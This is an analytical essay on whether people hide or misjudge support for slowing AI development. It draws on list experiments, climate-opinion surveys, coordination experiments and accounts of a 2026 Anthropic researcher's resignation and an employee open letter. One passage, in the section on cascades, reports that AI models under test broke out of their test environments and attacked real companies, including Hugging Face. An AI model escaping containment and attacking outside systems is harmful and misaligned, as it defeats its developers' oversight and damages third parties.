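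A double list experiment gets more information from the same people by using two lists and showing each group the sensitive statement in a different list. Listo, Muñoz and Sansone (2025), in *Measuring the Sources of Taste-Based Discrimination Using List Experiments*, ran several of these on a large national sample in Chile and found that people under-reported their discomfort with gay people at work when asked directly. Rinken, Pasadas-del-Amo and colleagues (2021), in *No magic bullet*, compared a list experiment with a direct question to measure how much people in Andalusia concealed anti-immigrant sentiment.

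Many people consider those views shameful, but it isn't obvious that they see wanting to slow AI the same way. A list experiment might even show less support for slowing AI than a direct question would, because caution sounds responsible and some people may claim to want more of it than they do.

People can also hide a view because they expect too harsh a reaction to it. *People consistently overestimate the social backlash of changing their political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes research showing that people expect their political peers to judge them more harshly for changing their minds than those peers really do, and that this fear tends to make them conceal the change. Someone who has recently turned against AI but works in an office that is enthusiastic about it may be making the same mistake. But the research concerned polarising issues, so it may apply less to AI, which most Democrats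 and most Republicans already agree is moving too fast.

### Measuring what people think others think

Researchers measure second-order beliefs by asking people to guess what percentage of a group holds a view, then comparing the average guess with the percentage of the group who say they hold it. Both questions have to ask about the same view. If the poll asked about a temporary pause and the guessers have a permanent ban in mind, their guesses will be too low even if they judge other people's views of a ban correctly.

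People asked to guess what others think usually lose nothing by being wrong, so they may answer carelessly or give a high figure to support their own side. Researchers therefore sometimes pay for accuracy, for example with a $5 bonus for anyone within three points of the poll result. Payment gives people a reason to report what they believe, but it can't supply knowledge they lack. Suppose a woman thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 20%, 50% or 80%, and her bonus shrinks with the square of her error. Her average squared error is 600 if she guesses 50% and 1,500 if she guesses 80%, so she does best by guessing 50%, even though she thinks 80% is just as likely.

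The poll result used for comparison can be wrong too. If some people falsely tell pollsters that they support a policy because doing so sounds virtuous, anyone who correctly guesses the true, lower level of support will seem to have underestimated it. The conclusions of a study of second-order beliefs therefore depend on how strong its evidence is that people answered the original question honestly.

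### A climate majority that takes itself for a minority

The best evidence from the United States comes from Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022), in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*. In April and May 2021 they asked 6,119 adults to guess what percentage of Americans were at least somewhat worried about climate change, and what percentage supported each of four policies. They compared the guesses with national polls from the same year by a Yale research programme, which had used the same survey company and policy descriptions.

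In the polls, 66–80% of Americans supported the policies, but the average guesses were that only a minority did (37–43%). For a carbon tax, support was 67% and the average guess was 37%. For solar and wind power on public land, the figures were 80% and 43%. Depending on the question, 79–88% of people guessed too low.

The error was similar across groups. Republicans guessed 5 to 12 points lower than Democrats, consistent with people partly assuming that others think as they do. But even Democrats' average guesses were below half. People with doctorates were off by 27 points and people who had never finished high school by 28. People were no better at guessing opinion in their own state than in the whole country. This suggests that people had a vague impression that climate action is unpopular and knew little about any particular policy.

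Sparkman and colleagues suggest several causes. People who watched conservative news and people in more conservative states made slightly larger errors, though these are correlations and the differences between states were only two or three points. Impressions of public opinion may also trail real changes, sometimes by decades, particularly when policy hasn't changed and so gives people no sign that opinion has. This resembles the lag in Gavrilets and colleagues' model. Frequent polling doesn't always prevent the error, since people made it even though the Yale programme had been publishing national polls on climate change for over a decade.

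Andre and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap worldwide. Their Global Climate Change Survey, part of the Gallup World Poll, asked people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income to fight climate change, and what share of others in their country would. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) reanalysed the answers of its 129,902 respondents in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, and report that 69% were willing but that people put the figure at only 43%. The gap was 44 points in Guinea and under 13 in France. People guessed higher in countries where more were willing, which fits the idea that they project their own attitude onto others and then adjust the estimate downward.

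Armin Falk, one of the survey's researchers, called the results "tremendously encouraging" in Anthropocene's *You're probably underestimating the willingness of your fellow citizens to act* (2024). They are less encouraging if people overstate their generosity. Nobody had to pay the 1%, and a respondent who guessed 43% may have been estimating how many people would actually pay.

*Rethinking pluralistic ignorance* gives that suspicion some support. Across five experiments with 5,081 participants, it found that people underestimated broad support for climate action, as in the earlier work, but overestimated how many others donated or engaged politically for it. If AI is similar, someone who wants a pause may underestimate how many people agree with her and overestimate how many are already acting. Learning that more people agree would then give her a reason to march, but learning that fewer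 are acting would take one away.

### Concern for future generations

Climate change is partisan in America, so it would be useful to know whether people misjudge each other on something less divisive. In *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations*, Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025) asked about 500 Americans how many future generations (25 years each, on a scale from 0 to 50) society and the government should take into account when making decisions. They asked another 500 to guess the average American's answers.

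For decisions by society, the average answer was 17 generations and the average guess was 13. For government decisions, the figures were 16 and 13. For the number of generations before people's moral concern runs out entirely, they were 28 and 21.

None of these questions mentions AI. Law and colleagues bring it up only in their discussion, where they suggest that people might press for policies such as curbing the development of dangerous AI if they knew how widely others shared their concern.

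They also write that Americans "drastically underestimate" each other, which seems too strong. The gaps are between a quarter and a third of a standard deviation, while those in the climate study were around one standard deviation or more. Part of the gap may also come from how people read the word "average". The standard deviation of people's own answers about society's decisions was as large as the mean, which suggests that a minority with answers near 50 pulled the mean well above what a typical person said. Someone who pictured a typical American would guess below the mean even if they judged that person correctly.

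### Guesses drift towards the middle

People misjudge percentages of all kinds, including ones that involve no opinion. In YouGov polls, Americans guessed that 30% of adults were gay or lesbian (the true figure was about 3%), 29% were bisexual (4%) and 21% were transgender (0.6%). *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups* (Guay, Marghetis and colleagues, 2025) attributes such errors to how people handle proportions in general. Weisberg's *Muslims, Gays, and Vowels* describes earlier work by some of the same researchers, who found no sign that people's attitudes to a particular group added to the error.

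The same habit would make people underestimate any large majority. Carbon Brief's *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action* reports survey results on environmental policies and behaviour in which "small proportions were overestimated and large ones were underestimated". On this view, the gaps in the climate studies may have little to do with climate in particular.

How much of them could it explain? In a simple version of the theory, an unsure person blends what she knows with a default, the figure she would give if she knew nothing. If the default is 50%, her guess follows

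odds of the guess = (true odds)^γ

where the odds of a share p are p/(1 − p), and γ measures how much she knows, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (the exact figure). A γ of one quarter turns YouGov's true figures of 3%, 4% and 0.6% into guesses of 30%, 31% and 22%, very close to what people said. The table applies the same value to the climate results.

| View | True share | Average guess | Guess from drift alone |
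|---|---|---|---|
| Support a carbon tax | 67% | 37% | 54% |
| Support solar and wind on public land | 80% | 43% | 59% |
| Support a Green New Deal | 66% | 38% | 54% |
| Worry about climate change | 66% | 43% | 54% |
| Would give 1% of income (125 countries) | 69% | 43% | 55% |

On these assumptions, drift accounts for about 40% to 60% of each gap. It can't account for the rest, because a drift towards 50% never turns a majority into a minority. Even people who knew nothing would guess 50%, and the average guess in every row is lower.

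The distribution of the guesses is also evidence against a pure drift to the middle. Sparkman and colleagues found that guesses bunched around 50% and 25%, although 75% is just as round and much nearer the truth. In the study of future generations, the average guess for society's decisions was further from the middle of the scale than the true figure was. This is weaker evidence, because nobody has shown that people with no idea of the answer would guess the middle of the scale, 25 generations.

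But the default need not be 50%. People who know nothing might guess about a third, perhaps because most groups that pollsters ask about are minorities. With that default and a γ of only 0.1, the theory's predictions are within seven points of every guess in the table and of YouGov's three. The theory would then also predict that people guess about 40% for something true of 90% of the country. That is hard to believe about owning a phone, but less so about opinions, which people can't see. *Rethinking pluralistic ignorance* also concludes that general, rational ways of estimating proportions can produce both the underestimates and the overestimates.

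So drift probably explains about half of the climate gap and might explain nearly all of it. Even then the errors could matter, because a person who believes she is in a minority may act on that belief whatever caused it. But drift undermines the inference that something about climate change, such as intimidation or slanted news coverage, has misled people. If someone found a gap on AI, they would likewise need to compare it with the gap on a dull subject before concluding that it was due to something about AI.

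### What nobody has measured about AI

No published study appears to have asked people to guess how many others fear AI, want a pause or want stricter regulation. No one seems to have run a list experiment on those views or compared anonymous answers with named ones.

The most closely related study, *Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* (2026), reports a survey of 309 people and three laboratory experiments with about 250 people each. Participants consistently underestimated how positive others were about AI, which made them less willing to adopt it. This finding makes it risky to assume that people underestimate how many others are worried about AI. It doesn't imply that they overestimate how many others want a pause, because someone can like using a chatbot and still want its makers to slow down.

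Other research compares people's views of themselves with their views of others, but not on this question. Chung, Kim and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,004 Americans for *I see a double-edged sword*, asking how ChatGPT affects them and how it affects other people, and related the difference to their support for regulating it. *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026) reports that people expect others to use AI to write messages more than they would themselves. If people also assume that everyone else is eager to use AI, they may conclude that few would support a pause, but that is a guess.

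A single survey could fill most of the gap, and part of it already exists. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) found that 67% of 1,509 American adults favoured a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations were in place, and 16% opposed it. Researchers could put the same question to a new sample and pay another group a bonus for accurately guessing the result. The second group could also guess at a few familiar facts that are true of about 67% of Americans, which would show how far guesses drift when nobody has anything to hide. With γ at one quarter and a default of 50%, drift alone would bring the average guess for the pause down to 54%. If people guessed 54% for both the pause and the familiar facts, that would suggest no special error about AI. If they guessed 38% for the pause and 54% for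 the facts, they would be underestimating support for the pause by more than drift explains, as happens with climate change.

The researchers should also ask people what they think the average guess was, to find out whether those who guess correctly realise that others do too. It would also be useful to ask how many people would attend a march. If 1% would go, the same drift would produce a guess of 24%, so people might greatly overestimate others' willingness to march even while underestimating their support for a pause.

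To look for hidden views, the survey would need a list experiment with about 3,000 people in each group, and a comparison of anonymous answers with ones that colleagues will see. The sensitive statement should be strong, such as wanting all work on more powerful AI to stop, because people already say freely that AI is moving too fast.

Among the general public, people hiding their views seems unlikely to be the main reason the marches are small. People have little to fear from expressing the mild view, and nobody has produced evidence that they conceal the stronger one. Employees of AI companies are a separate case. We don't know whether the public misjudges its own opinion on AI. The climate results make it quite likely that people would underestimate support for a pause, but drift alone would produce that error and still leave most of them believing, correctly, that they were in the majority.

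## Testimony from inside the AI companies

Employees of AI companies risk more than the general public by calling for a slowdown, so they are the most likely to be hiding a wish for one. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. He added that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but "express fear privately".

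Coxon claims that his colleagues understate their fear of AI, but preference falsification means misrepresenting what one wants. A researcher may be afraid of AI and still want her company to build it, because she expects a rival to build it less carefully. So even if Coxon is right, his colleagues may not be hiding a wish to stop.

### What speaking up can cost

AI companies pay researchers partly in shares, which vest (become the employee's own) only after a set period. In Axios' *Scoop*, Coxon says he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. They might have been worth a great deal. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

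Coxon's loss of the shares is better evidence that he was sincere than that Anthropic punishes employees for speaking out. He lost them because he resigned, not because of what he said. He could have waited until November, collected the shares and then posted the same words. Three colleagues publicly agreed with him without resigning.

Some companies have also restricted what people may say after leaving. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares that had already vested. OpenAI then said that it would not take back anyone's vested shares, and released most former employees from the promise. The next month, current and former employees of several AI companies published an open letter on the right to warn about AI. AI for Less Suffering lists their four requests:

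- no non-disparagement agreements that cover concerns about risk
- an anonymous way to report such concerns inside the company
- freedom to criticise the company to regulators and the public
- no retaliation against employees who go public after other processes have failed

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, grants part of this. It protects some safety staff who report catastrophic risks to managers or the authorities, but not those who post about them on X. Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, so either he wasn't bound by any such promise or he was willing to break it.

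An employee's standing among colleagues is harder to measure, and the wish to protect it may lead people to hide either worry or a lack of it. At a company whose chief executive warns about the dangers of AI, calling the risk negligible may be more awkward than calling it serious. TechSpot quotes Coxon as saying that many people at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized" the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood them well. If so, worried employees would have more reason to keep quiet at OpenAI, and unworried employees at Anthropic.

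### The letter of July 2026

Six weeks before Coxon resigned, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, but they asked the US government to back international work on technical and political tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. According to Fortune (2026), such tools would have to verify that a slowdown was happening and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

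Employees could sign the letter under their own names or have the website show only their employer, and they could add a comment. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list of signatories saved on 28 July, when 867 people had signed by name and 267 without, for a total of 1,134. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. By the next day, 1,224 people had signed and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi). That post also includes Andrew Trask's count of the share of each company's staff who had signed. The shares are approximate because Trask took the staff numbers from LinkedIn.

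| Company | Signatures | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Anthropic's employees may have signed more often because they were more worried, because they had less to lose by signing, or because it was awkward not to sign when their chief executive had. The totals are consistent with all three explanations.

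About 96% of the staff in the table did not sign. Fear of exposure was probably not the main reason, because staff could sign anonymously and only about 1% of the combined workforce did. Some may have distrusted the promise of anonymity, but probably many more never saw the letter, disagreed with it or didn't care enough to sign, particularly since the staff numbers include people in jobs such as sales and recruiting.

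The option to sign anonymously did matter to those who used it. Engadget reports that about half of the roughly 450 Google and OpenAI employees who signed an earlier letter, supporting Anthropic in a dispute with the US Defense Secretary, gave their names. In July, about three-quarters of signatories did. Safety in numbers could explain the increase, but the earlier signatories were also taking a rival's side against the government, while the July signatories were asking for something that two of their employers endorsed.

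John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed the letter to create common knowledge. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google who also signed, wrote that coordination would become possible once people at the AI companies, and in China and the United States, saw that all the others also thought AI had to slow down.

However, the list didn't establish that they all thought so. David Clyde of OpenAI commented that he was afraid of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't believe the current pace was dangerous yet. Both could sign because the letter sought only the option of slowing down. A colleague who read their names without their comments would not have learned which of them wanted to use it.

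The letter's mild wording helped attract signatures. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that wants to halt work on superintelligence, went through the letter clause by clause and called it "softpedaling". He wanted it to say that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control. thezvi preferred Soares's sentence but thought the word "stop" would have lost many signatories. Softening a letter to win more signatures makes a larger group visible but reveals less about what its members want.

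Even so, several people went much further than the letter in their comments. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called building machines smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "insane and suicidal". Swante Scholz of Google worried that his own company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe more likely. Both published their comments with their names and employers, which is hard to reconcile with a general fear of speaking out.

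### September 2026

Coxon was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. In the post announcing his resignation, he accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he urged other employees to rethink their work.

Within about a day, three Anthropic researchers had publicly agreed with Coxon. Evan Hubinger led the company's work on alignment, making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who stressed that he was not speaking for the company, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly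 accurate" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

People outside Anthropic also spoke up. Alex Turner said he had left Google DeepMind in June over similar concerns, according to Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had warned by 10 September that most people could die. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) notes that he had long expected AI to take off fairly gradually and be made safe.

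On 12 September the head of Coxon's former company called for a slowdown himself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes his three steps. First, Anthropic would give independent evaluators the same access as its employees, whatever other companies did. Next, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, governments would extend the coordination to authoritarian countries.

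Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but later added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could hold back releases instead. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported a slower pace, and that Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed the evaluators but warned against letting a few companies control AI.

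### A cascade or a shared alarm

This was a cascade in Kuran's sense only if each speaker made it safer or more rewarding for the next to speak, and the next would otherwise have stayed silent. The speed of the replies fits that description, and so does the fact that researchers who still worked at Anthropic joined in. Nolan identifies their participation as the difference from earlier resignations.

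Coxon, Hubinger and Marks had all signed the July letter under their own names, as had their chief executive. Hubinger and Marks had therefore already spoken publicly before September, though their September statements about extinction went well beyond the letter. Replies to a famous post also cluster in time even when nobody has been waiting for permission to speak, because people comment on news when it happens.

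Many people could have spoken at once without a cascade, because they had all received the same bad news. That summer, AI models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments and attacked real companies, including the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei listed the Hugging Face attack among his reasons for wanting a slower pace, along with signs that AI systems were beginning to help build their successors. If each speaker had reacted to these events independently, the result would have looked much like a cascade.

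Amodei wrote that he had become convinced "over the last few months", and Christiano also described a change of mind. If their accounts are accurate, their views changed, not just their willingness to state them. Outsiders can't easily verify this, because someone who had hidden his fears for years would have an obvious reason to say they were new. Dated e-mails or minutes could settle it. For now, the best evidence is how much more Amodei asked for in September than in July, when he signed a request for the means to slow down. The increase fits his account, but he may also have held these views already and become more willing to voice them after the July letter did him no harm.

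The chief executives behaved more like people with thresholds than the researchers did. Altman wrote that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI "in recent weeks", so people there had been talking about it in private before he endorsed it in public. He endorsed it within hours of Amodei, and matched the one step that Anthropic had already promised to take. A company that admits outside evaluators loses less to its rivals if they admit evaluators too. But that incentive need not involve any fear of disapproval, and the two men's statements would not be a cascade if they had arranged them beforehand.

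The public's reaction changed more clearly than the speakers did. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the time he spoke to Axios. Lichtenberg compares this with 6.1 million for a similar post by Jan Leike when he left OpenAI in 2024, and about a million for Mrinank Sharma's when he left Anthropic in February 2026. He attributes part of the difference to public anger about data centres, which had grown since February. He also suggests an "availability cascade", Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's term for the process by which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. This can happen with true or false claims, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right.

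### What the companies' leaders had already said

People in the industry had been talking openly about extinction for years. In May 2023, Altman and Hassabis signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the uproar over Coxon's post as the moment millions of people discovered a debate that was already routine among researchers.

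This is a serious objection to the idea that the industry was hiding its fears, but it doesn't refute Coxon, who accused executives of softening their fears, not denying them. A chief executive who signs a one-sentence statement and then talks to reporters mostly about curing diseases may well sound calmer in public than he feels. In the quoted parts of their replies to Coxon, Hubinger and Marks confirm that people in the industry are afraid, but they don't directly address whether those people sound more afraid in private. Benton's "broadly accurate" may cover that claim, but only in general terms.

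Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI, provides some evidence about private conversations. PC Gamer quotes his testimony that Hassabis had expressed concerns very similar to Russell's own, including that companies were in a race they couldn't pull out of. Russell's account is second-hand, and the private views it describes differ little from the position Hassabis took publicly by signing the 2023 statement.

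A better test would compare anonymous and named answers from employees at several companies about how likely they think extinction is and whether they want a pause. Comparing the answers by seniority would also test Marks's claim that senior people worry more. The many famous names on the July letter are weak support for that claim, because the organisers may have concentrated on recruiting senior people, as thezvi thinks they did.

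### Candid people in a race

People at AI companies may say exactly what they think and still carry on with the work. Coxon described Anthropic's staff as "locked in a race", convinced that nobody else would act responsibly. The Next Web likewise calls the situation a trap rather than hypocrisy. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beneath the July letter that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally.

Whether greater openness would help depends on what a company gains by racing while its rival slows down. Suppose two companies each value a joint slowdown at 3 points, a race at 1, and slowing down alone at 0. If racing alone is worth 4, because the winner takes the market, each company will race whatever the other does, even if it learns that its rival is frightened. If racing alone is worth 2, because the winner might lose control of what it builds, each company will slow down if it trusts the other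 to do the same. Klingner's hope for common knowledge assumes something like the second set of values.

Fear of extinction makes the second set more likely, because it makes winning less appealing. But companies that distrust each other will still race, and a company can't inspect a rival's computers to see whether the rival has kept its word. This is why the July signatories wanted verification tools. A company whose staff openly admit their fears could therefore behave just like one whose staff hide them.

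### Doubts about motives and evidence

Axios reports that critics suspect Anthropic and OpenAI of using the warnings as advertising, exaggerating the power of their products to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would favour them over smaller competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. If exaggeration were the whole explanation, insiders would be less afraid in private than in public, but Coxon claims the opposite.

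Coxon lost shares, which is evidence against the theory in his case, though he kept his shares in OpenAI. His loss is not evidence about the motives of Amodei, who stood to gain from a successful listing. A chief executive can be sincerely afraid and also glad that his fear is good for business, so his motives may be impossible to establish.

Other critics think the insiders are sincere but wrong. Newport argues in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that the danger lies in one narrow kind of system, an AI agent that has hacking tools and runs for days without supervision. Newport doubts that such agents can become superintelligent, and guesses that the companies pursue them because of a quasi-religious belief in superintelligence.

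Coxon gave outsiders little to check. In September, Fortune (2026) complained that he hadn't named any leaders who ignored warnings or described a specific decision, and quoted the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting". He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but worried that it might later. His claim about private fear is also hard to check, because he didn't say which executives he meant or what they had said.

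### Politicians and safety advocates

In *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger*, Soares argues that politicians and AI safety advocates outside the companies also soften in public what they say in private. He urges them to state their concerns plainly.

The claim is hard to check in the case of politicians, because most of the evidence is private conversations that the other party has good reason not to confirm. Lichtenberg reports that Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about 48 hours of Coxon's post. Cruz may have thought so for years, been frightened by the post, or noticed how many voters had seen it. Lichtenberg also lists Senator Bernie Sanders's bill as part of the political response, but Sanders had announced it five days before Coxon resigned.

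A commenter on thezvi's post who occasionally talks to policymakers offered another explanation. The commenter wrote that policymakers know they can't judge which dangers matter, and that public statements by credible people give them "cover" to act. A politician who needs cover may be hiding a firm opinion or may equally be waiting to form one. Researchers could survey legislators anonymously about what they want done about AI and compare the answers with their speeches and votes.

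The evidence that advocates soften their language is better, since thezvi openly defended the July letter's vagueness. But an advocate who chooses a milder word to recruit more allies isn't necessarily falsifying a preference, because she may be bargaining with potential supporters rather than protecting herself from a penalty. The stronger view isn't always secret, either. Soares published his objections, and thezvi wrote that he would have gone further than the letter.

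### What followed

The executives' agreement did not halt the race. Nolan reports that OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one on 28 August, two weeks before Altman called for pacing. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The Sanders and Casar bill remained in committee, although several of the people it would restrain had said publicly that AI development should slow down.

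## Experiments on what people do when they learn about others

John Schulman signed the July letter to create common knowledge, which would be pointless unless people act differently once they know that others agree with them. Psychologists and economists have tested this by giving randomly chosen people information about others and comparing their behaviour with that of people who weren't given it. The effect depends on what people learn and what they are deciding. Saudi men did more to help their wives find jobs after learning that other men approved of women working, but students in Hong Kong became less likely to join a march after learning that more classmates planned to go than they had guessed.

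### Hot dogs and buns

*The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (Thomas, DeScioli, Pinker and colleagues, 2014) studied people who could gain by taking a risk together. It included four experiments with 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. Participants played a baker deciding whether to make hot dog buns, which was a gamble because the butcher would make hot dogs only if their price was high enough.

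The researchers varied who knew the price and who knew that the other knew it. Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* describes four conditions:

- A messenger told the baker the price but didn't tell the butcher.
- The messenger told both, but the butcher didn't know that the baker knew.
- The butcher also knew that the baker had the price, but not that the baker knew he had it.
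- A loudspeaker announced the price to everybody.

Only about 10% of bakers took the gamble in the first condition, and just under half did in the second and third. More bakers took it after hearing the loudspeaker than after receiving any of the messages.

Common knowledge therefore helped, but many people acted without it. In the electronic mail game, two perfect reasoners stay at home even after a hundred messages, whereas nearly half of these bakers took the risk after one or two. A newspaper poll might also move some people to act, even though it falls short of common knowledge.

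The game left no room for free riding, because a baker who made no buns got no share of the hot dog trade. In a later review, *Common knowledge, coordination, and strategic mentalizing in human social life*, De Freitas, Thomas and colleagues (2019) distinguish altruistic cooperation, in which people help others at a cost to themselves, from mutualistic cooperation, in which they help both themselves and others. They count coordination as mutualistic. The bun experiments show that common knowledge helps people who are already in a coordination game. Because the researchers designed the bakers' task as a coordination game, the experiments can't show whether a march for a pause is one too.

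### Saudi husbands

In Saudi Arabia, social norms required a woman to get approval from a male guardian, usually her husband or father, before she took a job. Fewer than 15% of women were in the labour market in 2017, according to J-PAL's *The Effects of Misperceptions of Social Norms on Female Labor Force Participation*. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) found that the vast majority of young married men privately supported women working outside the home but substantially underestimated how many others like them agreed, which is pluralistic ignorance in the strict sense.

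The main experiment involved 500 married men. The researchers told a randomly chosen group of them how much support there really was, then gave all of them a chance to sign their wives up for a job-matching service. Signing up was costly, so it measured the men's support better than asking whether they approved. The men who had learned the truth were more willing to sign their wives up. In the 2018 working-paper version, the researchers report that four months later these men's wives were more likely to have applied and interviewed for a job outside the home.

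This is the best evidence here that correcting pluralistic ignorance can change behaviour. The effect lasted for months and appeared in what the wives did as well as in what their husbands told the researchers.

Telling the men what others thought probably worked because each man could act alone. Suppose a husband rates the benefit of a second salary at ten points and the harm he expects from his neighbours' disapproval at twelve, so he does nothing. If he learns that most of them approve, the expected harm might fall to four, and he then signs his wife up even if no other man does the same. He also can't free ride, since his household gets a second salary only if his own wife works.

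A march for an AI pause has neither of these features. The closer comparison is an office worker who tells a manager enthusiastic about AI that she would like a pause in development, or a legislator who publicly supports one. Accurate polls could make both of them more willing to speak up if they overestimate the disapproval they would face, but nobody has established that they overestimate it.

The Saudi finding about misperception has held up in part. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh, repeated two of the original questions and largely found the same underestimation. It found markedly different patterns on three questions about how women's work affects the family. A student might know that his classmates favour women working and still misjudge what they think it does to children, so correcting one misperception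 may not correct the other. The same could happen with AI, since someone may have heard that most people want slower development without knowing how many want a pause.

### A march in Hong Kong

Every 1 July, the anniversary of Hong Kong's return to China in 1997, the city's democrats marched against Chinese Communist Party rule. About half a million people came in 2003, and the government withdrew a national security bill. *Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) used the 2016 march to test whether people are more or less likely to protest when they expect others to.

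A week before the march, the researchers e-mailed every undergraduate at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. They asked the students who responded whether they planned to go, and offered them a small bonus for correctly guessing what percentage of the other respondents planned to. The true figure was 17%. The day before the march, the researchers reminded a random two-thirds of the students of their guesses and told them the true figure. Two weeks after the march, they asked all the students whether they had gone. The analysis covers the 1,234 students who had grown up in Hong Kong and completed all three surveys.

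The average guess was 15.8%, which is nearly right, but individual guesses ranged widely. When students who had guessed too low learned the correct figure, their forecast of the share of classmates who would actually march rose by about 4.5 percentage points. The forecast fell by about 9.5 points among those who had guessed too high.

Their own attendance moved the other way. The counts in this table follow from the percentages and group sizes that Cantoni and colleagues report.

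| First guess | Marched without learning the true figure | Marched after learning it |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 10 of 288 (3.5%) | 8 of 585 (1.4%) |
| Too high | 1 of 113 (0.9%) | 18 of 248 (7.3%) |

Learning that more classmates planned to march cut attendance by 2.1 percentage points, and learning that fewer did raised it by 6.4. Granovetter's and Kuran's models both assume the opposite. The rise was large for a brief message. Cantoni and colleagues compare it with studies of American elections, in which impersonal mailings got about 1% of the people they reached to vote and door-to-door visits got nearly 16%.

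Only 37 students marched, so a few students deciding differently could have changed the results. A split as lopsided as the one in the bottom row would occur by chance about once in a hundred times. The fall in the top row is significant only at the 10% level, so the evidence that good news about turnout discourages people is weaker than the evidence that bad news encourages them.

Students told that marching was popular would presumably have been more likely to go if they wanted to please the researchers, or if they took the march's popularity as a sign that the cause was good. Both are common problems in such experiments, but neither can explain the result, because both would have pushed it in the other direction.

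The students might have lied about attending, since the march opposed an authoritarian government. To check how frank they were, the researchers ran list experiments on four political opinions with 1,576 students. About 47% said directly that they supported independence for Hong Kong, and the list method's estimate was not significantly different. But only 22% said directly that they supported violence in pursuit of political rights, and the list method's estimate was 17 points higher. Students hid the most dangerous opinion and stated the others openly, so they probably told the truth about attending a peaceful march.

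Comparing the two full groups would have hidden both effects, because they nearly cancelled out. Of the students who learned the true figure, 3.1% marched, compared with 2.7% of those who didn't learn it. A trial on AI could miss such effects too if its designers didn't ask people for their guesses first.

The students also overestimated turnout. On average they expected about 155,000 marchers across the city, but 26,000 came. Among the students, 17% planned to go and 3% did, an even steeper drop than the Dutch researchers found for the demonstration in The Hague. One reason may be that a bookseller who was supposed to lead the march, and whom mainland authorities had previously arrested, announced that morning that he would stay away because he feared for his safety.

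### Why good news kept students at home

Free riding is the obvious explanation, though not in Olson's version, because a purely selfish student would stay at home whether she expected 26,000 marchers or 155,000. The news can have mattered only to students who cared about more than their own interests and thought their presence would matter more at a smaller march. Cantoni and colleagues found some support for this, since among students with similar political views, those who scored higher on altruism and reciprocity were more likely to march.

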